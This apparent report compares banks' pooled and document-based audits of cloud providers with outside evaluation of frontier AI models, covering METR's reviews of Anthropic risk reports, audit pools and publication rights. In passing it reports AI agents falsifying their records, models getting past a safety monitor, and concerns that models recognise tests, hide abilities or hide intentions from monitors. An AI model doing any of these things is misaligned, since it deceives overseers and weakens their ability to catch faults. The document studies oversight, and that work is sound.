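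Members of the group use their own internal auditors rather than hiring one audit firm to act for everybody. They may bring in outside help, but only under their own direction. Each member pays its own staff and travel costs. Members may discuss methods with institutions thinking of joining, but they can't share any findings about a particular provider.

The pool is also workable because the group examines only the "security OF the cloud", meaning the buildings, hardware, networks, platform software and the provider's own staff. These are much the same for every customer. "Security IN the cloud", such as which of a bank's employees can open which files, differs from bank to bank, so each bank has to audit it alone.

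The audit group was still largely unproven in April 2018, but Deutsche Börse Group's *Deutsche Börse and Microsoft reach a significant milestone for cloud adoption* (2019) reported that the audit group had finished the Azure audit in 2018 and would repeat it every year. By then Deutsche Börse had signed a contract that allowed it to run regulated work on Microsoft's cloud. So pooling was more realistic than the Dutch banks had feared, at least for institutions with an audit department and an available lawyer.

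### The audits on record

Most of what the public knows about pooled audits comes from the audited companies. *Earning customer trust through a pandemic* (Urbas, 2021) is Google's account, and AWS, Amazon's cloud business, has posted an account after most of its recent audits. But the Worshipful Company of Information Technologists (WCIT, 2025), a City of London livery company, and the accounting firm Grant Thornton jointly announced the London audit.

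| Pool and provider | Size of the pool | How the auditors worked | Account by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collaborative Cloud Audit Group, Google, 2020 | 39 members | About six months, entirely remote | Urbas |
| Collaborative Cloud Audit Group, Amazon, 2022 | More than 50 members | February to December, remotely and in Seattle, Dublin and Frankfurt | AWS |
| Collaborative Cloud Audit Group, Amazon, 2023 | More than 50 members | Remotely and in Arlington, Virginia | AWS |
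| Collaborative Cloud Audit Group, Amazon, 2024 | Not stated | February to December, with all fieldwork on site at two locations, in Europe and North America | AWS |
| German insurers, Amazon, announced in 2024 | 35 insurers | Remote, by one outside firm | AWS |
| German insurers, Amazon, announced in 2026 | 36 insurers | Remote, by the same firm | AWS |
| London Cloud Pooled Audit Group, announced in 2025 | Not stated | With Grant Thornton | WCIT |

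The membership figures for the Collaborative Cloud Audit Group cover the whole group. Only some members take part in any one audit, so probably well under 50 institutions sent auditors to Amazon in 2022.

The group uses the Cloud Controls Matrix, a catalogue of security measures from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, for its audits of Amazon. Auditors choose the parts that matter most to them. According to AWS, in 2024 they looked at how Amazon protects customers' data, responds to security incidents, controls its most powerful user accounts, manages changes to its systems and oversees its own suppliers. They also checked whether customers could take their data elsewhere.

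The pandemic ruled out the site visits that the Google audit would normally have involved, so the auditors looked at evidence in shared folders and met Google's specialists by video. Christina Hepp, an audit manager at Commerzbank, said in Google's post that Google had been very open about its processes and live systems, and that the auditors had checked documents, reviewed samples and interviewed experts. According to the post, the result could "reasonably satisfy" members' own risk assessments, which is cautious wording for a provider's publicity.

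Amazon quotes members praising its security assurance team after the 2022 audit for "exercising constant pressure for the timely delivery of information", which must have been pressure on other people at Amazon. It also quotes their thanks after the 2023 audit for helping "to advocate on CCAG's behalf". Auditors with an unrestricted right apparently still needed allies inside the company to get what they had asked for. An AI evaluator should expect the same, and would do well to ask for a named person whose job is to chase the answers.

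The German insurers instead appointed a single security firm, DCSO, to audit Amazon for all of them. Many of the 35 insurers in the first audit belong to larger groups that could also use the report, so it covered over 70% of the German market by revenue. The second covered over 63%, but this was measured by premiums, so the two figures don't show a decline. Two people from the insurers sat in on the second audit's interviews, whereas insurers in the first audit knew about the interviews only from DCSO. The insurers found the second audit efficient, but said planning and coordination still took a lot of work.

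Grant Thornton and a member of the livery company developed the London scheme in 2019, but a completed audit wasn't announced until January 2025. The announcement doesn't name the provider. In April 2024, Grant Thornton had told a meeting of internal auditors that a pilot with Google covered its planned scope at a much lower cost than separate audits, according to the IIA's *Heads of Internal Audit Virtual Forum* (2024). That pilot may have been the audit announced in 2025.

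Members have also written about pooling. IIA Netherlands' two-part article *Pooled audits on cloud service providers* (2020) describes Dutch auditors' experience of auditing two providers in 2018 and 2019, and *Cloud auditing* (2022), from the European Banking Federation, the banks' European lobby, covers the subject as well. But the audit reports are private. Only the participants and their regulators can read the results of the Amazon audits, so an outsider can learn where the auditors went and for how long, but not whether they found anything serious or whether Amazon fixed it. Even the public list of audits depends on what the provider chooses to publicise. Amazon said in July 2025 that the next cycle had begun, but a year later the AWS blog's page on the group had no post about the cycle's completion.

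### What pooling saves

In Girg and Bahnemann's example, two institutions each need 100 units of audit work, 80 of which are the same for both. If they audit separately, the provider has to support 200 units. If they pool their audits, it supports the shared 80 once and another 20 for each institution, for a total of 120.

The example extends to larger pools. Let *n* be the number of members, *c* the days of shared work and *s* the days of work that each member needs only for itself. A member that audits alone spends *c* + *s* days. In a pool it spends *s* + *c*/*n* + *k* days, where *k* is the time it spends on coordination. The provider's burden falls from *n*(*c* + *s*) to *c* + *ns* days, assuming that each day of auditing takes up one day of its staff time. The table assumes that *k* is 10 days, which is a guess.

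| | Each member alone | Each member in the pool | Provider, separate audits | Provider, pooled audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 members, 80 days shared | 100 | 70 | 200 | 120 |
| 40 members, 80 days shared | 100 | 32 | 4,000 | 880 |
| 40 members, 40 days shared | 100 | 71 | 4,000 | 2,440 |

Once a pool has a few dozen members, the overlap between their audits matters more than the number of members. With 80 shared days, pooling can cut the provider's burden by at most 80%, and a pool of forty already cuts it by 78%.

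Pooling also allows a deeper audit with little extra work from each bank. If forty members decide to double the shared work from 80 days to 160, each spends 34 days instead of 32. A bank auditing alone could not double the depth of its audit with two more days' work. This is a better argument for pooling than the days it saves. Many of those savings are imaginary, because a small bank that would have needed 100 days to audit Amazon on its own would probably not have done so at all.

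Real figures are scarce. Hellios, a company that runs shared reviews of suppliers, says that one review served 14 buyers and saved 7,000 hours. *Unlocking pooled audits* (Atlas, 2026) repeats the claim without showing the calculation. The saving works out at 500 hours, or about 60 working days, for each buyer, so the figures in the table are at least roughly the right size. But Hellios sells the reviews, and its figure depends on assuming that all 14 buyers would otherwise have done the same work themselves.

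### Where a pool can go wrong

A pool focuses on what most of its members use. If thirty-nine banks rent ordinary servers in Frankfurt and one relies on an unusual database in Dublin, the pool may never examine the database. The fortieth bank still has its own audit right, and the 20 days in the example are meant for this. Using them takes some determination, because the bank's auditors have already spent their budget on the pool and the provider can point out that it has just had an audit.

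Banks are tempted to free ride, since a bank that lets others do the work saves nearly all the cost of an audit. The Collaborative Cloud Audit Group deals with this by requiring participants to send staff and withholding the results from everyone else. This protects the pool but excludes institutions too small to spare an auditor, which have the most to gain. The German insurers' method suits them better because they can pay a share of the fee instead, but members know less about how good the audit was. Neither method does much about a member that sends its least experienced auditor and relies on the others' work.

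The most serious problem with pooled audits is that every bank in the pool misses the same things. Suppose a provider has a hidden fault, and a bank auditing alone has a 30% chance of finding it. If ten banks audit independently, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. A pooled audit with better people and more time might have a 60% chance. In this example, pooling doubles each bank's chance of finding the fault but raises the chance that nobody finds it from about 3% to 40%.

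The comparison understates the case for pooling. Ten banks wouldn't really run ten audits, and if only two did, their chance of finding the fault would be 51%, lower than the pool's. The audits also wouldn't be independent if all the auditors worked from the same checklist. And if only one bank found the fault, it couldn't warn the other nine without a waiver.

Still, the worry has some basis. In 2023 Amazon ran training sessions for the group's auditors in Paris, Barcelona and London before they began, according to AWS. This was sensible because the auditors needed to understand the systems, but they all learned about them from the company they were about to audit. The best protection is probably to have more than one pool. At least two pools audit Amazon, and they work from different catalogues. The German insurers use one from Germany's federal information security office.

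### A pool for frontier models

Developers will also face many audits at once if outside access becomes normal. A government institute, two or three private evaluators, an insurer and a group of banks might all want to examine the same model in the same month. Each would need a contract, security checks on its staff, an account on the developer's servers and time with the same few engineers.

Some joint work on AI models already exists. In late 2024 the British and American government institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. In July 2025 an international network of such institutes published a joint exercise on AI agents, covering leaks of sensitive information, fraud and hacking, though it focused more on comparing testing methods than on assessing any particular model. That August, Anthropic and OpenAI published results of tests each had run on the other's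 models with some safeguards relaxed. METR's team at OpenAI also drew on two organisations, but only METR had an agreement with OpenAI.

These exercises show that testers can work together and that competing developers can open their models to each other. But the testers never had a right that a developer was bound to honour, so they skipped the first step of the banks' procedure. Possible members of a standing pool differ a lot in the rights they have.

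| Possible member | Basis for access | What it would bring | What it would want to examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government institutes | Mostly consent, though the EU's AI Office has legal powers | Staff with security clearance, secret tests | Weapons, hacking, loss of control |
| Banks and other large customers | Contract | Purchasing power, experienced auditors | The service they buy |
| Insurers | Terms they could attach to a policy | Money, and a reason to estimate losses accurately | Harm that leads to claims |
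| Private evaluators | Consent | Skill in testing models | The dangers they specialise in |

A pool of banks alone would have a firm audit right but little interest in testing a model for chemical weapons risks. Evaluators on their own would ask better questions, but a developer could turn them away. A mixed pool would be harder to run but could combine the banks' audit right with the evaluators' better questions. Under the European rules, a bank can appoint somebody else to use its audit right, so a group of banks that depended on the same model for fraud checks could appoint an evaluator such as METR or Apollo Research to examine it. The evaluator would be limited to the service that the banks buy, but within that service it could test whether the model deceives its users, and the developer couldn't simply withdraw the evaluator's access. The AI Office, which has the power to appoint independent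 experts, could similarly appoint several evaluators for a single examination.

The members could share a good deal:

- **Access:** one secure system on the developer's servers, one round of staff checks and one copy of the model retrained to stop refusing, which the developer deletes at the end.
- **Facts about the model:** its version number, standing instructions and safeguards, so that everybody knows they tested the same thing.
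- **Records and interviews:** incident reports, the developer's own test results and notes of conversations with its engineers.

But unlike the banks, members couldn't share everything. An evaluator's test questions lose their value if they leak, and a government won't show secret material on weapons to an insurance company. Some results are dangerous too, such as a working method for making a toxin. So members would run their most sensitive tests separately and share only their conclusions with the others.

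Members of a pool would do better to share access to a model but run their own tests. *AuditBench* found that the ranking of the tools changed with how the researchers had trained the hidden behaviour into a model, so nobody knows in advance which method will find the fault in a new one. A pool that agreed on one set of tests would reproduce the banks' shared blind spot in a field where methods are much less settled.

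Pooling saves less time when evaluators run their own tests. Suppose six evaluators each need 60 days of a developer's time, of which 30 go on contracts, security checks, setup and interviews. Working separately, they would take up 360 days. If they pooled those 30 days and kept their own tests, they would take up 210. The saving of about 42% is much smaller than the 78% for forty banks with 80 shared days, but it may be enough to persuade a developer to accept six evaluators instead of two.

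A pool also has to be ready before the model is. The 2024 audit of Amazon ran from February to December, and a frontier model may have a successor within that time. Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators of two Claude models had about a week. The pool's members would need to sign their agreement, vet their staff and settle most of the scope in advance, so that the audit could start as soon as a new model was ready.

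Without a right to enforce, a pool of evaluators can't demand anything, but its members can refuse together. They might agree to refuse any test shorter than the 20 working days that Charnock and colleagues recommend, or any terms that rule out looking at the safeguards. A developer that wants to advertise outside testing would then have to meet the pool's conditions or find a less well-known evaluator, which it might well do. Refusing can also deprive the public of information. METR accepted a narrow scope at OpenAI, and if it had held out for a better one, nobody outside the company might have learned that agents had falsified their records.

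Refusal would work better if the pool included the few evaluators whose approval matters, and better still if a large customer promised not to buy without that approval. Banks had that kind of leverage from the start, yet one respondent told the EBA in 2017 that audit rights were usually the hardest part of a cloud contract to negotiate.

One part of the banks' arrangement requires no leverage. Developers could waive confidentiality between the evaluators they already admit, so that an evaluator who sees a model behave strangely can ask another whether it saw the same. At present, two evaluators bound by separate agreements could each hold half the evidence of a fault without learning that the other has the rest. A developer would give up very little by allowing them to talk, since both already know its secrets.

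## When certificates and reports can replace inspection

A bank that does not belong to an audit pool and has no auditors to spare must still check its cloud provider, usually by reading certificates and audit reports that the provider supplies. AWS offers many of these, and financial firms can download them without speaking to anyone at Amazon. People outside a frontier AI developer are in a similar position, because much of the information they receive comes from reports the developer wrote.

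### What a bank learns from the documents

ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. To get a certificate, a company decides which offices, systems and services to include, lists the risks to them and picks controls for those risks. A certification firm, which the company hires and pays, checks that the company has this system for managing security and that it meets the standard. The firm returns each year for a shorter check and repeats the full one after three years. The certificate is often only a page or two long and gives the company's name, the scope and the dates. A bank learns from it that the provider handles security risks in an organised way, but learns very little about how well any particular control works.

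A SOC 2 report is longer and more useful. An accounting firm, again paid by the provider, gives its opinion on the provider's security controls and, if the provider wants, on controls for other matters such as availability. In a Type 1 report, the accountants judge whether the controls were well designed on a given date. In a Type 2 report, they also test whether the controls worked over a period, often six months or a year, and list the tests and any failures.

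Suppose the provider promises to cut off departing employees' access within a day. The accountants might pick 25 departures, look up when each person's access ended and report that all 25 were on time. The bank sees that result but not the 25 records or the accountants' working papers. It also learns nothing about systems the provider left out of the report's scope, which may include its subcontractors' systems. Even if everyone is honest, the sample can miss late cases. If the provider is late in 5% of all cases, a random sample of 25 will contain no late case about 28% of the time (0.95²⁵ ≈ 0.28).

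### The conditions for relying on them

Paragraph 91(b) of the EBA's 2019 guidelines lets banks use certificates and audit reports that the provider makes available, though Pinsent Masons says banks can rely on them only "to an extent". Under paragraph 92, a bank that has outsourced a critical or important function must judge whether the documents are adequate and sufficient, and must not rely solely on them over time. The guidelines don't set a time limit, but a bank could probably rely on SOC 2 reports alone for its first year and would not be complying if it did so for ten.

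Paragraph 93 allows a bank to use the documents only if it meets eight conditions. The bank must:

- (a) be satisfied with the audit plan for the outsourced function;
- (b) ensure that the scope covers the systems and key controls the bank has identified, and compliance with the relevant rules;
- (c) assess the content thoroughly on an ongoing basis and check that it isn't obsolete;
- (d) ensure that future versions will cover the key systems and controls;
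- (e) be satisfied with the auditor's aptitude, including its qualifications, its rotation and the rechecking of its evidence;
- (f) be satisfied that the auditor worked to widely recognised standards and tested whether the key controls operate effectively;
- (g) have a contractual right to request a wider scope, as long as its requests are reasonable in number and frequency;
- (h) keep the contractual right to carry out its own audits of critical or important functions, at its discretion.

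Under these conditions, using a report saves less work than it seems to. A bank must identify its key controls before it can tell whether a report covers them, and a small bank that reads reports to save effort may never have done so.

For cloud contracts, Regulation 2024/1773, which supplements DORA, repeats paragraph 92's ban on relying solely on the provider's reports. The reason, according to the ECB's July 2025 cloud guide (ECB, 2025), is that a bank that compromises on audit rights may lose the ability to review the arrangement independently. If the provider also shares few details, the bank may have no first-hand knowledge of the provider's premises, systems, subcontractors or contingency plans.

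The ECB then says that "most entities rely solely on the [cloud service provider's] statements and third-party certifications". It gives no figures, but it directly supervises the euro area's largest banks, so it is in a good position to know. If it is right, the practice that paragraph 92 was meant to prevent was still normal six years later.

The guide applies the same reasoning to disaster recovery and monitoring. A bank should examine the provider's disaster recovery plans and tests instead of relying only on a certificate, and the tests should cover failures ranging from a single component to a whole region. For critical functions, the bank should also have its own monitoring tools, because the provider's may not be enough. The law firm Jones Day (2025) reads the guide as barring internal auditors from relying solely on certifications or SOC reports. The guide has no legal force, so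 the binding rule is the one in the regulation.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers the risk that the company's models will contribute to a catastrophe. One section deals with misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its developer didn't intend. Anthropic bases its case there on eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities and that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have escaped its notice. It also lists weaknesses in the case, such as the possibility that models recognise tests more often than it believes. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

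For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), three METR researchers worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report. They call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had engaged them before it announced much wider access for independent evaluators in October, and they did not get that access.

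METR had worked with more evidence before. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on internal materials, written answers and interviews with staff. When METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March, it could also use its own measurements of the model.

Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk was low as of July, as Anthropic had said. They thought so mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

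How long a safety verdict lasts depends partly on the reasoning behind it. A verdict based on working safeguards may also hold for a more capable successor with the same safeguards, but one based on the model's limited capability becomes weaker with each improvement.

The reviewers also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which led them to think that its monitoring, one of the main safeguards, was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold the examples, since describing how models got past a monitor could help others do the same. But the public could not know that the omissions mattered until someone who had read both versions said so.

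Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. It commented on the review before publication, and the reviewers then made minor changes but kept all their conclusions.

### The eight conditions applied to a frontier model

The first condition concerns the audit plan. Anthropic chose the claims and the supporting evidence, and METR received the finished argument. The reviewers could say that the evidence was insufficient, but they couldn't plan a different investigation. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR instead ran its own assessment of the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. An outsider who wants a say in the plan would do better with that kind of assessment.

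A bank must also compare the scope with its own list of key controls, but no agreed list exists for frontier developers. Anthropic organised its report around misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that audits should cover a wider range of risks, including model theft and users' addiction to AI. Anthropic's scope was better than a bank's would be in one respect, because it included Model 2, an unreleased model that customers never used. However, the METR reviewers looked at only one section of the report.

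Reports on AI models also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's report covered the period to 15 July and came out on 14 August, and METR's review followed on 20 October, 97 days after the cut-off. Cloud customers have a similar problem with SOC 2 reports, and providers, rather than their auditors, often fill the gap with a letter stating that nothing important has changed. Brundage and colleagues propose instead that auditors list the assumptions behind each finding, and that the finding lapse automatically when any assumption stops being true. For instance, a finding that assumed monitors read every internal agent's actions would lapse as soon as the company exempted a group of agents from monitoring.

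Outsiders also can't ensure that the next report will cover the same ground. In its August report, Anthropic explained changes it had made since the previous one, including new thresholds for automated research and for chemical and biological weapons, and revised rules on redaction and outside review. Some of these may be improvements. But a bank would still want a contractual promise that the provider wouldn't drop a key control from next year's report, and nobody outside Anthropic has such a promise.

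Competence is the easiest condition for METR to satisfy. Rotation is harder, because METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports repeatedly since 2025 and few other organisations could take over. Familiarity helps with a subject this complicated, but a reviewer that made a wrong assumption in the first review may repeat it in later ones. The reviewers also couldn't recheck the evidence behind the report, because they had only the report. Anthropic's document includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, which may catch errors but does not amount to a second audit.

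Of the conditions, AI reports are furthest from meeting the one on standards and testing. There are no settled technical standards for testing dangerous capabilities. ISO 42001, a newer standard for how companies manage AI, is closer in kind to ISO 27001 and doesn't establish how a particular model behaves. A reviewer who only reads documents can't test whether a control works.

Anthropic's biological weapons filters show why that matters. They are supposed to stop a model from helping anyone build such a weapon, and Anthropic first deployed models with them in May 2025. The Next Web reports that the filters were off for about 133 million contractor chats until April 2026. Anthropic disclosed this itself in the August report. An auditor doing the equivalent of a SOC 2 Type 1 review in December 2025 would have read a description of sensible filters and approved the design. Finding the gap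 required checking whether the filters were running on each type of traffic.

A bank can point to a clause in its contract when it asks its cloud provider for a wider scope, but outsiders have no such right with AI developers. Anthropic has a trust that can request an external review of a risk report, but the trust had not done so, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*. Criticism sometimes has a similar effect to a contractual right. METR (2026) found in May that the February report's section on automated research didn't adequately support its conclusion, and METR expected Anthropic to update the public version in response.

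The last condition is the right to carry out one's own audit. METR had no such right when it wrote the October review, and Anthropic could have stopped it from publishing. Anthropic gave METR much more access for its next assessment, which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR drew on extensive non-public data for the resulting *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning. METR might have reached the same view from the report alone, so this doesn't prove that the extra access made the difference. But following up this sort of doubt usually requires an inspection.

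Readers of the November assessment also had to take much on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still disclose the redactions and describe in general terms what was missing.

### How much confidence a report deserves

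A bank can judge roughly how much to rely on a SOC 2 report by whether it is Type 1 or Type 2. AI reports have no accepted equivalent, so two reports that are both described as "independent review" may rest on very different work. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make the difference visible. Higher levels require more access, which can include a model's internals, its training process, records of how the company uses its computing power and makes decisions, and interviews with staff.

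| Level | What a reader can believe | Access the auditor needs | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A particular system has the properties described, if the company's information is right | Some non-public information, much of it supplied by the company | The best of current practice, and the proposed minimum for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | The company as a whole manages its risks as described, with less taken on its word | More non-public information, covering the organisation as well as its models | The proposed near-term goal for the leading developers |
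| AAL-3 | The same, with fewer assumptions left unchecked | Deeper access across the company's systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | The company hasn't deceived the auditor about anything important | Enough to detect deliberate deception | Not yet feasible |

METR's October review doesn't fit neatly on this scale. Its question covered the whole company, which belongs at AAL-2, but the reviewers relied on the company's statements more than even AAL-1 would suggest. The November assessment was probably closer to AAL-2. The two would have received the same label if it were based only on the breadth of the question.

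The top level, AAL-4, requires stronger assurance than banks get from a SOC 2 report. An accountant who tests 25 employee departures normally assumes that the provider's personnel records are genuine, and detecting forged records would take a different kind of investigation. Whether AI needs that much assurance depends on what the report's reader will use it for. AAL-1 would probably be enough for a hospital choosing a model to summarise its notes. Two governments that had agreed to limit training but didn't trust each other would want AAL-4, which isn't currently achievable.

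Several of the proposal's 40-odd contributors work for organisations that might carry out such audits, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in more auditing. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of developers that includes the leading American ones, gives outsiders a smaller part. It writes that third-party assessments "can complement – but do not replace" a company's internal safety work. Outsiders can confirm the company's tests, try different methods or supply missing expertise. In the Forum's account, the developer decides when to bring them in and how deep their assessment goes.

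Paragraph 93 lets the bank, which relies on the report, decide how deep the review should go. The Forum leaves that decision to the developer under review. It describes outside work as valuable "in appropriate contexts", which allows a developer to decide that the context isn't appropriate.

In what the Forum calls a holistic review, outsiders check whether the evidence supports the safety conclusion. METR's October review is an example. Such a review can expose a circular argument or a selective use of data. But the Forum accepts that the documents reviewed describe how a company intended its safeguards to work, which may differ from how they perform under stress, and that a review doesn't cover later changes to the system. The ECB gives similar reasons for telling banks not to rely on certificates alone.

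### The case for reports, and for keeping the right to inspect

The best argument for reports is cost, since one SOC 2 audit can serve thousands of customers. The savings could be greater for AI, because rerunning a developer's tests takes skilled people and a lot of computing. If a reviewer finds a gap in the reasoning after a week of reading, nobody has to pay to repeat tests that couldn't have supported the conclusion.

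Reports are also safer than inspections. METR's reviewers could read a document without a login to Anthropic's systems, so they had no login for anyone to steal. And when a provider answers a standard set of questions every year, its customers can compare the answers with last year's or with a competitor's. The findings of one-off inspections by different teams are rarely as easy to compare.

A weakness of certificates and reports is that the audited company usually decides what they cover. Even an honest cloud provider will naturally begin with its oldest and best-run services, and even an honest AI developer will naturally write about the dangers it has studied. Reading the documents more carefully doesn't fix this, because an auditor can be right about everything that was covered while the fault is in something that wasn't.

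For frontier models, outsiders can reasonably rely on reports for some questions but not for others. Who can log in to the servers that store the weights is an ordinary security question, and a good Type 2 report can largely answer it. But even the developer has no settled method for testing whether a model hides its intentions from its monitors, so a report on that is closer to a research paper than a certificate, and outsiders would want to try to reproduce the result.

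A bank that keeps its right to inspect benefits even in years when it only reads the report. Suppose a provider would save an amount *g* by neglecting a control. A customer inspects with probability *q*, the inspection finds the neglect with probability *d*, and the provider then loses *L*. Neglect pays if

*g* > *q* × *d* × *L*

If nobody can inspect, the chance of inspection (*q*) is zero, and neglect is always profitable unless something else exposes it. If *q* is 5% and an inspection has a 60% chance of finding the neglect (*d*), neglect stops being profitable once the loss from being caught is more than about 33 times the saving. Losing a large bank's business could easily cost a provider that much.

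The provider cares about the chance that *anyone* inspects. If 2,000 banks hold the right and each has one chance in a thousand of using it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 86%, assuming they decide independently. They may not, since a reassuring report will discourage them all at once. Still, a right that almost no cloud customer uses can deter the provider to some extent. A frontier developer might face three or four evaluators with such a right, so each would have to use it fairly often to have the same effect.

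The right to inspect also helps when a report raises a doubt. Jurkovic and colleagues suspected that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared, but they could only publish the suspicion and hope that Anthropic would let somebody look. With a right to inspect, they could have asked for a sample of the monitor's alerts and checked what staff had done about them. A company that knows the reviewer can do this has more reason to be forthcoming in the report.

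An audit right that nobody has used may not work when it is needed. The bank won't know whom to call, and its auditors may not understand the systems. An AI evaluator likewise needs to have staff vetted and accounts set up before an incident. A short yearly inspection of one or two controls chosen by the evaluator would keep these arrangements working and help check whether the reports are accurate.

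## Who chooses the evaluator and who may publish

A developer can let an evaluator inspect its models and still pick the evaluator, pay for the work, edit the report and decide who reads it. An evaluator can be independent in some of these respects and not others, though people tend to treat independence as a single question. For example, METR took no payment from Anthropic for its latest assessment there, but Anthropic could cut any non-public information from the published version.

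### How banks settle it

When a bank uses its right to audit a cloud provider, the bank or its supervisor chooses the auditor. A contract that let the provider veto the choice would probably break the EBA's ban on terms that impede an audit. Banks also pay for their own audits. Members of the Collaborative Cloud Audit Group, for example, cover their own staff and travel. Supervisors pay their own examiners, often out of levies on the banks they oversee, but a bank can't withhold its levy because it dislikes a finding. The main exception is the SOC 2 report, for which the provider hires and pays the accountants.

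Under the group's procedure, the provider checks the facts before the auditors finish their report but otherwise has little part in the editing. The report then goes to the participating banks and their regulators, and almost nobody else sees it. A bank that is unhappy with the findings can press the provider to fix the problems or can take its business elsewhere, and a supervisor can push the bank to do either.

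### Whether secrecy needs power behind it

Bank auditors get by without a right to publish. The argument that AI evaluators can't runs like this:

1. Finding a fault does good only if the news reaches somebody who can get it fixed or protect people from it.
2. A bank's auditor reports to people who can do that, so keeping the report confidential costs little, and it keeps details of the provider's defences away from attackers.
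3. A private AI evaluator usually reports to the developer it has just examined, and to nobody else with power over that developer.
4. Unless the evaluator can publish, then, the developer alone decides whether anything happens.

The second premise is too favorable to banking, because supervisors may not use the power they have. The ECB found in 2025 that most banks still relied solely on their cloud providers' statements and certificates, and supervisors could have acted on this at any time. Outsiders can't read the audit reports, so secrecy shields inactive supervisors as well as providers from outside scrutiny.

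The third premise leaves out the developer's board, which can order changes, and its safety staff, who may have been asking for the same changes. A private warning is also faster than a published report if the company is willing to act. But an evaluator needs the right to publish only when the developer would rather do nothing.

Even if all the premises hold, the argument doesn't justify publishing everything. An evaluator who discovers how to get past a model's biological weapons filters should tell the developer and perhaps a government, but should not publish the method. The public needs to know that the filters failed and whether the developer has fixed them. The argument also allows an alternative to publication, in which evaluators report their findings to a powerful body, as bank auditors do.

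### The offers of September and the talks that followed

In September 2026 the heads of several developers said they would welcome embedded evaluators, whose staff work inside a developer with nearly the same access as employees. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI agreed that evaluators should have "editorial independence".

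On 13 October, Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks. According to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026), both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on, though only one of the two sources said so.

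Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before decide on their own methods, findings and publications. It keeps a right to review and approve reports by new firms while those firms learn how its models work. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports. It usually removes secret details, and evaluators can disclose that it made large cuts.

Anthropic has a fair reason to be careful with newcomers, who can easily misread a test result, but a right to correct factual errors, like the one cloud providers have, would deal with that. A right to approve the report goes much further, and it applies to the evaluators whose reputations protect them least if they object. OpenAI's terms leave open who decides whether a cut is large.

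The terms can be looser than this. Stan adds that Reuters saw one contract stating that laboratories already using it let evaluators publish confidential details without the company's consent. The article doesn't name the laboratories or describe any limits on publication.

### Why developers want control

The companies' main fear is that embedded staff will take secrets to rivals. An employee who joins a competitor takes one company's methods along, but an evaluator who works at Anthropic in the spring and OpenAI in the autumn could learn both companies' methods without changing jobs. The evaluator can't unlearn what they saw at the first company and might reveal it unintentionally at the second. For example, an engineer could infer from the evaluator's reaction to an idea that a rival had tried it and given up.

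People also move between these organisations. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that an Anthropic employee had recently left to work at METR. Evaluators are also attractive targets for thieves. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models, and attackers later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and only the researchers directly involved may know about an unreleased model, which they discuss by codename (METR, 2026).

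Anthropic also has a reason for its cuts that is partly about safety. It told METR that they were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If rapid progress is dangerous, a report explaining how one company had sped up could add to the danger. This reason is sound, even though it also suits Anthropic commercially.

Cloud audits rarely require information that would help a provider's competitors. A bank's auditor wants to know whether Amazon promptly revokes departing employees' access, and the answer would be of little use to Google. In AI, the secret and the evidence of risk can be the same piece of information, as another of Reuters' sources pointed out. A rival would benefit from knowing how much computing power went into a model, and an evaluator needs the same figure to work out why the model improved.

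One of two protective measures under discussion, according to Reuters, would have the developer's employees watch embedded teams at work. This might deter theft, but an engineer is unlikely to tell an evaluator that the company's monitoring is poor while a colleague watches. Recording what evaluators do on the company's computers, but not observing their interviews, would inhibit staff less.

The other measure would stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This seems reasonable for individuals, since large accounting firms audit competitors by using separate teams. Extending the ban to whole organisations would do more harm, because so few can do the work. METR's assessment of early 2026 covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a single month, and an organisation-wide ban on similar work would prevent such comparisons.

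### The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions

More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations had set out terms before the Reuters story appeared. They signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September. Signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and a former chief AI officer of the US National Security Agency. They ask for at least the following:

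1. **Independence.** Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. Developers don't own or govern them, have no other significant business with them, and never make payment depend on the findings.
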